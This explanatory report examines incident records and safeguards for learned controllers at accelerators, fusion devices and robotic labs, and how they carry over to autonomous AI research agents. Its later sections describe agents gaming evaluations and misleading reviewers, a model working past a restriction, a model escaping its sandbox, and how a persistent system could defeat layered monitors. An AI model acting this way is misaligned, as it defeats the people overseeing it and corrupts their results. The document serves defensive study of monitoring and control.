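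Expert time limits how many samples can be checked. If a careful analysis took one hour, checking all 353 samples from the 17-day campaign would take almost nine 40-hour weeks. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory that has to wait for human analysis may be no faster than a traditional one. Checking only the 40 reported successes would take one week, but wrong identifications in the other samples could still mislead the search.

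Software could reduce the expert's workload by passing on only the doubtful cases. Dara left unexplained peaks in five of its 20 reaction products. At that rate, about 88 of the 353 samples would need an expert, which is roughly two weeks' work. The expert would also have to check any samples with several equally good answers. The A-Lab could keep all these results out of its reaction records until someone had resolved them. Work on the affected targets would have to wait, but the robots could continue with the others.

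## What incident records show and leave out

Outside chemists could challenge the A-Lab's identifications because its developers had published the X-ray patterns. Nobody had to report the errors as incidents, and the reporting systems at accelerators and laboratories would not have covered them. Those systems mainly track lost operating time, injuries and hazards. Their designers did not have learned controllers in mind, so the records only partly show whether such controllers have caused harm.

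### Trips, interruptions and accidents

An interlock that trips when a signal crosses its limit has worked as intended. An interruption costs operating time, whatever its cause. An accident damages equipment or injures someone. These categories can overlap. At the ALS, for example, a trip that stops the beam is also an interruption.

Counting trips and accidents together is misleading because trips can become more frequent as a facility becomes safer. Suppose one laboratory sets tight limits and has 100 trips in a year but no accidents, while another sets loose limits and has five trips and one destroyed magnet. A combined count gives 100 events for the first laboratory and six for the second. The 88 interlocks during training on PSI's Injector 2 would also look alarming in such a count, although the training used a hundredth of the usual setup current.

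Facilities can also count one problem several times. At the LHC, a beam loss can make a magnet quench, or lose its superconductivity, and the cryogenic system then needs time to cool it again. In CERN's fault records, staff link "child" faults to the "parent" fault that caused them, and they recorded 90 such links in 2015.

### CERN's fault tracker

CERN started its Accelerator Fault Tracking project in February 2014 to answer questions such as "Why are we not doing physics when we should be?" People had previously recorded faults in many unrelated systems, which made it hard to see where the problems were and how long they lasted (Roderick, Martin and colleagues, *Accelerator Fault Tracking at CERN*). The tracker at first covered only the LHC but now covers almost all of CERN's accelerators. Staff recorded and reviewed more than 12,500 faults in 2024 (Heron, Felsberger and colleagues, 2024,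 *Fault Tracking in 2024*).

Operators can enter faults by hand, and software also detects them. *Automatic Fault Identification and Recording in the CERN accelerator complex* (Hostettler, 2024) describes a separate recorder for each accelerator that looks for the root cause of each fault and passes information about current faults to the machines downstream. This helps CERN trace a missing LHC beam to a fault in an earlier accelerator.

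Mikulec (2024) notes in *2024 AFT Mid year report* that people sometimes assign a fault to the wrong system or don't yet know its cause, and that automatic assignment isn't fully reliable either. Experts therefore review the faults every Monday.

The tracker is mainly meant to reduce downtime, so a bad correction by the learned splitting controller in the Proton Synchrotron might have appeared in it if the beam was held up, but probably not if an operator fixed the problem without delaying the beam. The published descriptions cover how CERN assigns a fault to a system, but list no field for whether an operator, a script or a learned controller sent the last command. CERN publishes statistics from the tracker, but according to Wilk's *Accelerator Fault Tracking (AFT)* (2016), the records themselves are for operators, equipment groups and management.

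### The Department of Energy's occurrence reports

US national laboratories have a more formal duty to report. The Department of Energy's *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017) requires facility managers and contractors to classify an event within two hours of discovering it. Berkeley Lab, which runs the ALS, applies this order in its safety manual. Since August 2025, some other facilities have followed a separate order, the department's *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025).

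The 2017 order has three levels of report:

- High-level events include a death, an injury that requires at least five days in hospital, a fire that disrupts normal operations for more than four hours, and a formal shutdown for safety reasons. The facility must submit a written report within two business days and a final one, with any causes and corrective actions it has identified, within 60 days.
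- Low-level events include most broken bones, hospital stays of more than 48 hours, and an unintended shutdown that reduced safety. The written report is due within ten business days.
- Informational events include near misses and anything else that a manager considers a safety concern.

The definition of a near miss excludes many events that would be useful for judging learned controllers. It requires an unexpected physical event in which only luck prevented a reportable injury. If a controller missteers a beam and the machine protection system stops it, the event is not a near miss because a barrier worked. The order does cover the activation of certain safety systems in response to a real danger, but only at nuclear facilities. It also sets no cost threshold for damaged equipment, so a ruined magnet may be reportable only if it affects safety or a manager is concerned.

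The department automatically publishes final reports in its central database, but its program offices may let facilities keep informational reports in local systems, so a near miss may never become public. The order requires reports to explain what happened, where, when and how, but not to state whether a person or software issued the command. An investigator could include this in the description, but an outsider couldn't search for it reliably.

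### Tokamak logs and laboratory accidents

Tokamaks store the measurements and commands from every discharge under its number, so nobody has to decide whether a disruption is serious enough to log. Researchers at DIII-D used these records to trace the failure in discharge 193277 to the preset minimum on beam power. Outsiders usually see only the discharges that researchers choose to publish. The papers on learned controllers at DIII-D and TCV don't describe a standard label for discharges controlled this way.

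Chemistry laboratories generally report injuries rather than experiments. US employers must report a worker's death to the safety authorities within eight hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. These rules may not cover a student who isn't an employee. The reports describe the injury and how it happened, but have no standard field for recording an automated command.

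What counts as a near miss varies by institution. UC Santa Barbara's *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting* defines the term much more broadly than the Department of Energy does, and includes equipment failures, unexpected reactions and breaches of safety procedures. A robot breaking a glass door would be a near miss under the university's definition, but under the department's only if luck had prevented an injury. The university may publish a case as a lesson for others if the person who reported it agrees.

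Serious warnings can also go unrecorded. *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) describes a 2010 explosion at Texas Tech University in which a graduate student lost three fingers. The student had made about 100 times as much of an explosive compound as the laboratory's informal limit allowed. Federal investigators found two earlier near misses in the same research group, including one that the student had witnessed, but the university had formally documented neither.

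An accident that injures nobody can attract even less attention. At the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, a system that refilled liquid nitrogen failed over Christmas 2023, and nobody noticed for five days. About 47,100 biological samples were destroyed. Buntz puts the estimated loss at tens of millions of dollars and contrasts such cases with explosions, which lead to immediate investigations.

| Record | Who reports | Threshold | Public? | Field for an automated command? |
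|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN fault tracker | Operators and detection software | A fault that affects operation | Statistics and talks | None described |
| Department of Energy reports | Facility managers and contractors | Listed injuries, hazards and safety events | Final reports in the central database | None required |
| Tokamak discharge logs | Control system and operators | None; every discharge | Usually only selected discharges | Commands logged, but no standard label described |
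| Chemistry laboratory reports | Employers; individuals for near misses | Serious injury; near misses vary | Varies | No standard field |

### What CERN learned from the 2008 LHC accident

A full investigation contains much more than a fault record, as the accident that stopped the LHC in 2008 shows. On 19 September, engineers were testing the circuit that powers the main bending magnets, with no beam in the machine and no machine learning involved. CERN traced the accident to a faulty electrical connection between two superconducting magnets. An electric arc punctured the enclosure that held the liquid helium. The helium escaped into the insulating vacuum around the magnets, where the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it and pushed magnets off their supports.

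About six tonnes of helium escaped, and CERN had to remove 53 magnets for repair or cleaning. The LHC did not restart until November 2009. CERN said nobody had been at risk and that the safety systems had performed as expected, although its director general called the accident "unforeseen". These statements are compatible because the existing protection could not detect a fault in one of these connections early enough to prevent the damage.

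CERN's follow-up report of December 2008 describes two kinds of change. CERN would add a system to protect the connections between magnets, which required about 2,000 additional electronic crates and 160 kilometers of signal cable. It would also install more and larger relief devices to keep the excess pressure from exceeding the design value of 0.5 bar, limiting the damage even if the new protection system missed a fault. Engineers also revised their worst case for a helium release, because the accident had shown that the old one was too mild.

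A log entry that gave only the affected circuit and the downtime would have led to none of these changes. If a learned controller had been raising the current that day, someone writing a brief report might also have called the accident an AI failure, even though an ordinary program raising the current in the same way would have done the same damage.

### What the search for accidents finds

As of December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented public case in which a learned controller, an optimizer or a laboratory agent injured someone or caused major damage to a facility. Interruptions are easier to find. The PSI optimizer tripped the beam at full current, and two of the DIII-D discharges under the tearing-avoidance policy disrupted, though the researchers considered one unrelated to the policy. These cases are known because the researchers described them in their papers.

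*Safe-SDL* makes the broadest claim about accidents, listing robot collisions and biological experiments in which errors compromised containment, as well as the overheating and incompatible chemicals mentioned earlier. It gives no laboratory, date or source for the individual accidents, so readers can't tell how serious they were or whether an AI system caused them. The broken glass doors at the Hein Lab are better documented, but a human programmer's mistake caused those.

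*Safe-SDL* also describes an AI-directed synthesis that produced an unwanted compound with the same mass as the intended one. The instrument couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued with the next reactions and ended up with a mixture. This was mainly a scientific failure. *Safe-SDL* cites earlier literature for the case but doesn't identify the laboratory.

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of an agent misled by its own software. The paper's language-model agent sets up Bayesian optimization for laboratory robots. In one experiment, the agent searched for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at 65 degrees, as measured by a camera.

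A second agent had written the program that ran the experiment, and the program recorded 180 degrees, a terrible result, whenever a trial failed. It did this when the optimizer requested 60% ethanol, which the robot couldn't prepare, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Later, the camera's backlight shifted slightly and the image software couldn't find the edge of the droplet, so the program also recorded a false 180 degrees for two mixtures with 30–36% ethanol, close to the best results so far.

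The experimentalist found the problem with the backlight but didn't tell the agent. When the agent reviewed the results, it still recognized that a failed measurement should count as missing data. With the operator's approval, it restarted from the 18 valid measurements. The final experiment used the most ethanol the robot could mix and gave the best angle, 67.8 degrees, so the false values had steered the search away from a useful region.

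No interlock tripped, nothing broke, and the main consequence was a few poorly chosen experiments. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for liquid-handling robots, warns that a failed run may produce no error message and may not show up in the robot's own log. The bad data can then affect every later experiment. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis campaign in which a language model made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

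### Why so few accidents are on record

One explanation is that learned systems have not operated for long enough. The calculation for the DIII-D discharges also works with operating hours. After T hours without an accident, the highest constant accident rate r that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is:

r ≈ 3 / T

The three overnight runs on Injector 2 lasted about 36 hours in total without an interlock, which rules out only rates above about one interlock every 12 hours. Most experiments in this field last hours or days, although routine services such as the CERN splitting controller have run for much longer.

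Limited authority is probably just as important. The CERN controller could change only three values, and most of the Osprey deployment at the Advanced Photon Source is read-only. Machine protection can also limit the effect of a dangerous command to a short interruption. A record without accidents is therefore good evidence that these restricted arrangements are safe, but not that the same software would be safe with more control.

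US national laboratories must report serious accidents and publish the final reports, so underreporting is less likely to explain a lack of recorded serious accidents there. It is a much more plausible explanation for a lack of recorded minor events, which mostly become public only if a system's developers choose to describe them.

When incident reports omit the source of a command, a machine-learning system's role could go unrecorded in events of any severity. The Department of Energy's database could already contain an accident in which an optimizer chose the setting, described only as an equipment fault. Nobody can estimate from such reports how common this is.

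Short operating times and limited authority probably explain most of the absence of serious accidents. The scarcity of reported near misses and interruptions is much weaker evidence of safety, because facilities don't have to report most of them publicly.

### The minimum record for attribution

To attribute an event, an outsider needs to follow a command from the data behind it to its effect on the equipment. A usable record would include at least:

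1. **The source of the command.** Each program needs its own identity, separate from the operator's account, and each command needs a number that stays with it until the result returns. The robot in the ethanol experiment lacks such numbers, so the software runs one experiment at a time to avoid assigning a result to the wrong mixture.
2. **The version in use.** This covers the model, its instructions or trained weights, the surrounding code, and all limits and thresholds, including who last changed them.
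3. **The data it received.** The record should show when each reading was taken and whether it was valid, and keep the raw measurement where possible.
4. **The proposal and its basis.** Möller and colleagues' software stores how it generated each suggestion, along with the model's prediction and uncertainty.
5. **The decisions about the proposal.** The log should show who approved, changed or rejected it, what they saw, and whether software clipped or blocked it.
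6. **The result.** This includes the value requested, the value sent, the value the device reached, and any interlock that tripped, with the signal and limit involved.
7. **Who had control.** Every handover, reset and rollback needs a time on the same clock as the protection system's log.

Osprey's audit log already records several of these items for Osprey's own agent. Combining it with the facility's protection records would show what happened after a command left Osprey.

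Raw measurements matter because a single number may not show why an experiment failed. In another of Möller and colleagues' experiments, the reported yield was exactly zero, which could have meant that no product had formed or that the analysis had failed. At the operator's request, the agent retrieved the original spectrum and confirmed that it contained no detectable product. In the ethanol experiment, however, the agent received no image that could have revealed the backlight problem.

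With a complete record, an outsider could distinguish the main causes:

| Likely cause | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| Optimizer or policy | It received valid data and requested a harmful value, which reached the device unchanged |
| Operator | A person sent the command, loosened a limit or changed a safe proposal |
| Surrounding software | A script sent the command, altered the value or presented bad data as valid |
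| Equipment | The command was reasonable, but a device or sensor failed |

Some events have several causes. In the ethanol experiment, a shifted light caused two of the failed measurements, the program turned them into false results, and the optimizer responded as designed. An agent had written the program, so classifying the event as a software fault would not rule out the AI system as a partial cause. On Injector 2, the reset routine caused trips that a reader could have wrongly attributed to the policy from a log that gave only the server's name.

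The record also has to include ordinary operation, because without the total operating hours an outsider can't tell whether five trips are many or few. *Safe-SDL* proposes reporting safety incidents per operating hour, by severity, and measuring whether logs are complete and protected from alteration. For agents that work only occasionally, incidents per command would be a better measure than incidents per hour.

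The Department of Energy could add one question to its official reports, asking whether an automated system proposed, issued or changed a command before the event, and refer to the detailed log for the rest of this data. Researchers could then find the relevant cases, but they still couldn't find near misses recorded in local systems unless the department also collected those.

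## Which safeguards carry over to autonomous research agents

An autonomous research agent chooses its own ideas, tests them and uses the results to decide what to try next. Most of these agents work in software, so their experiments consist of writing code, training models and comparing scores. They are unlikely to damage a magnet or spill a chemical, but they can leak data, break into other computers or produce false results.

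Anthropic has built several of these agents to study AI safety. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes agents that studied how to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes later agents that had a more clearly defined task. These agents had to retrain small language models to reduce ten known faults, such as deception, made-up claims and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

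Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, searched the web, chose a method and wrote a program to train the target model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents posted their code and scores to a forum so they could build on each other's work.

### How the agents' results were checked

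Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system then froze the paper so the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit the results. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another monitor compared the code with the paper. Approval applied only to that exact version of the code, and a separate evaluator scored only that version.

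For each test, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The evaluator combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all the tests. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. If it closes none of the gap on one test, the overall score is zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

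Each fault also had one further test that the agents never saw, and the top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten of these hidden tests. The agents' best methods also outscored the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, though the agents made roughly 150 attempts per fault and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None became a reported method, and only one, a lucky rerun, reached the top three in its ranking. A monitor found these cases by reading the agents' records afterwards, so the true number could be higher.

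### Four conditions behind facility safeguards

The safeguards at accelerators and other facilities work best under four conditions, which an agent that writes code and uses networks meets only in part:

| Condition | Example at a facility | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is a measurable signal with a known limit | Beam loss at LCLS | Holds for computing and network use, fails for dishonest or mistaken research |
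| People can list the permitted actions | The 14 values that the Injector 2 policy could set | Holds for access to resources, mostly fails for what a program does |
| Protection is independent of the controller | Machine protection on its own electronics | Partly holds, because the protection is usually software too |
| The system can reach a safe state quickly | Switching off the beam | Holds inside an isolated system, fails once the effects have spread |

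Facilities don't always meet these conditions either. A tokamak plasma can't be brought to a safe state quickly, and neither can a chemical reaction that has begun to overheat.

### Signals and limits

Some hazards of software research are easy to measure. A developer can meter an agent's processor time, storage and spending, and stop the agent when it reaches a fixed limit on any of them. If a training job should have no internet access, any outside connection is a fault.

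Dishonest research can't be detected by a simple measurement, the way an interlock detects a fault. A program that uses forbidden test data may look much like one that doesn't, so the code monitor had to judge what each program was for, much as an operator does when reviewing a script at the ALS. Honest mistakes are just as hard to measure, because a result can be wrong even when every instrument reading is normal, as happened at the A-Lab.

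A numerical score is also less trustworthy when the agent is trying to raise it. Suppose a method's true score is 50 and repeated measurements vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. An agent that reports only the best of ten runs will score about 53 on average without improving the method. Noise in a beam-loss monitor can cause a false trip or hide a small excess, but those errors don't come from repeating the measurement until the reading is favorable.

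Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures have no test, because they are new or because they were too rare in weaker models for anyone to build one. CERN likewise added protection for the LHC's magnet connections only after the 2008 accident.

### Listing what an agent may do

Osprey's list of permitted channels works because engineers know what each channel does. No one can write an equivalent list for a programming language, since harmless commands can combine into a harmful program. Chen and colleagues therefore let the agents write almost any training program and listed what was forbidden. The monitor then had to detect forbidden methods in code it had never seen.

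Checking each action separately becomes less useful as agents work for longer. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had not covered. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that because such a model is persistent, it has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a way past a restriction, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking single actions was no longer enough, and it added monitoring of the whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

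Engineers could cap the total change made by a controller that takes many small steps, such as CERN's splitting controller, but it is often unclear what quantity to cap for an agent's code.

Access to resources is much easier to list. A developer can specify which files an agent may read, how many processors it may use and which networks it may reach. Removing some of this access may barely affect performance. Chen and colleagues removed the agents' internet access in a test on sycophancy and detected no loss in performance. Removing the initial literature review, however, reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each comparison was a single run, so these results are only suggestive, but it is worth testing whether a prepared library can replace the live web for other research too.

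### Protection that the agent can't change

Chen and colleagues used the operating system to hide the final test data and a separate evaluator to score the models. Both are good examples of independent protection because they don't rely on the agent following instructions.

The code monitor was less independent, since it ran on the same model as the agents. Two monitors that each miss 10% of bad programs will both miss only 1% if their errors are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same ones. The Ariane 5 rocket's two identical guidance units both failed from the same fault. A monitor that shares an agent's model may also share its mistakes, even if it runs on another computer with different instructions.

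OpenAI has built the closest published equivalent to a facility's protection system. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, describes a combination of model training, isolation, software that blocks dangerous actions, and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection. It encloses each job in three layers: a sandbox that restricts permissions, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

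OpenAI strengthened this isolation after a research model escaped its test environment in July and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that in the same month, models in its cybersecurity evaluations took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test, though no real-world harm resulted.

Teams of OpenAI's strongest models now continually try to break through the barriers, which is a sensible test. The main difference from an accelerator is that these barriers are mostly software, and the models are good at finding flaws in software. Machine protection at LCLS runs on dedicated electronics, which a badly set magnet cannot alter. Cutting the cable to the outside world would be closer to a hardware interlock, but some path would remain because researchers still have to bring in code and data and take out results.

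### Stopping an agent within 35 seconds

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI can use to stop its research models. When monitoring software finds a job that should stop, it sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

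Of all the safeguards at facilities, stopping when permission lapses seems to carry over most directly. LCLS stops its beam unless fresh permits keep arriving. Similarly, if Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the research jobs it covers. This halt also doesn't require individual researchers to write a stop function into their programs.

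OpenAI's *Control Room* counts the 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, but deciding can take much longer. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. Halting the job faster once someone had decided to stop it would have made little difference. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, which makes the response more like an interlock.

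OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions during a halt that took 35 seconds to complete. By comparison, at most one more pulse should reach a faulty machine at LCLS.

Stopping is generally safer for a software agent than for a tokamak or a chemical reactor. A paused training job doesn't overheat, and in an isolated system people can usually delete its files and start again. This changes once the agent's work has effects outside that system. Nobody can take back data that an outsider has copied. A program the agent has already started may keep running after the model stops, and an agent halted halfway through changing a database could leave it unusable, much as a stopped robot arm can be left holding a dangerous substance.

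The effects of bad research can also persist after the agent that produced it is stopped. In an early test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution closed 65% of the safety gap in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. If the data had introduced a subtle flaw into Opus 4.8, stopping Sonnet 5 would not have removed it.

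### Review before wider use

OpenAI also reviews both the model and its safeguards before it allows wider use. A new model starts in the isolated research system. After a review, staff can use it for ordinary work, where it may reach the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure. OpenAI conducts another review before public release. In the research stage, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model outside the isolated system, safety depends much more on the model's own behavior.

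The team at Injector 2 took a similar precaution by training its policy at a hundredth of the usual setup current. The team could easily calculate how a higher current would affect the beam's power. Giving a model access to source code, however, changes the kinds of harm it can do, so its good behavior in isolation is weaker evidence of how it will behave with that access.

In other industries, a company may have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

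OpenAI's approach to incidents is broader in one respect than the Department of Energy's definition of a near miss, because the company investigates failed safeguards even if no harm followed. Any employee can also propose an incident for publication. But OpenAI decides what to disclose, whereas a national laboratory must report certain events.

### The dispute over reactors and power grids

Researchers also disagree about how far accelerator safeguards apply to other physical systems. Hellert and colleagues argue in their Berkeley workshop report that the safety rules developed for agents at accelerators "transfer directly" to small modular reactors, power grids and national security applications. These systems also need human oversight, limited permissions and protection that an agent cannot override. Hellert and colleagues recommend that facilities demonstrate that their AI systems are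 separate from hardware protection, and treat this as a measure of success.

Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze (2026) are more skeptical of applying existing methods. In *Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems*, they argue that standard machine-learning deployment is "untenable" for accelerators, reactors and uranium enrichment plants. Systems at these facilities must respond within strict time limits, use formally verified interlocks and let regulators trace every decision, which leaves little room for software that nobody can explain. Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze consider automating such facilities a separate engineering discipline.

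One proposal gives a conventional safety layer sole authority to enforce limits. The learned model would deliberately work slowly compared with the machine. A simulator would test each action the model proposed, and the safety layer would have to approve anything sent to the equipment. The model would start by giving advice and gain more authority only as evidence accumulated.

Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze work for Transmutex, the company behind the Injector 2 experiment, and describe their experience as "deploying and pitching" such systems at PSI and nuclear facilities. Transmutex benefits if customers believe they need specialist engineering. Its proposal is also stricter than its own experiment, in which the policy learned by trying actions on the live cyclotron and setting off interlocks. Many of the workshop's participants also have an interest, because they work at laboratories that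 would benefit if the Department of Energy followed the report's recommendation to invest in this area.

Both groups want people to approve important actions at first, and both want protection to remain separate from the AI system. They disagree mainly about how much work an existing design saves. The general principles probably apply to a reactor, but an accelerator's record is little evidence that a particular reactor has the right sensors, limits and safe state. For example, a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, so making it safe takes more than switching it off. The workshop report presents no test at a reactor or on a grid that would support a stronger claim.

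Transmutex's proposal would also suit some research agents better than others. For software, running a program in an isolated copy of the system can replace the simulator. But an agent that tests hundreds of ideas is useful largely because it is fast, and waiting for approval at each step would remove much of that benefit. Developers could reserve the slow checks for actions that affect anything outside the isolated copy.

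### When the system looks for a way around

The most serious objection to borrowing facilities' safeguards is that they were built for equipment faults and honest mistakes. EPICS access security, for example, explicitly does not cover the "sophisticated saboteur". Unlike a failing pump, an AI system that pursued aims of its own might try to evade the safeguards by hiding its actions, waiting for an opportunity or disabling its monitor.

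A system can behave this way without hostile aims. It may persist with an assigned task after someone has blocked the obvious route, as OpenAI's long-running model did. The agents that disguised banned plans to get them past their reviewer were trying to get better scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection", so the low rate of successful cheating doesn't show that the same checks would stop agents that were trying hard to evade them.

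Persistence undermines the usual argument for having several barriers. Suppose an agent faces three barriers, each of which fails on 1% of attempts, independently of the others. The chance of passing all three in one try is 0.01³, or one in a million. But if the agent can try each barrier 300 times and keep its progress, its chance becomes

(1 − 0.99³⁰⁰)³ ≈ 0.86

or 86%. A system that stopped at the first blocked attempt, and stayed off until a person had reviewed it, would bring the chance back to one in a million. LCLS already treats serious beam losses this way. Lightfall's agent, by contrast, could try two more routes after a guard had refused its first.

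Real software flaws are less random than this, because an agent that has found a flaw may be able to exploit it every time. Responding to the search for flaws therefore matters even more. Halting the agent after every refusal would be impractical, since agents often make harmless errors, but attempts to cross a network boundary or change a monitor are rare enough to justify a halt.

The objection is strongest against safeguards that depend on what the agent reports. An operator who reads only the agent's summary, or an investigator who relies on a log the agent can edit, may get a false account. The objection is weaker against a hardware interlock, which stops a missteered beam whatever the agent intended. AISI applies the same principle to software, arguing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

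Hidden aims would also weaken the evidence from a clean record. The earlier estimate that 300 successful runs rule out a failure rate above about 1% assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. A system that recognized the tests could pass all 300 and still fail later. Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that made Opus 4.8 more likely to recognize a test, which helps but can't rule out the problem.

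A better test is to have people or other AI systems attack the safeguards. Researchers in AI control do this by instructing models to misbehave and checking whether the monitoring catches them. The ion-trap laboratory attacked its own safety filter, and other facilities could do the same before giving agents broader write access.
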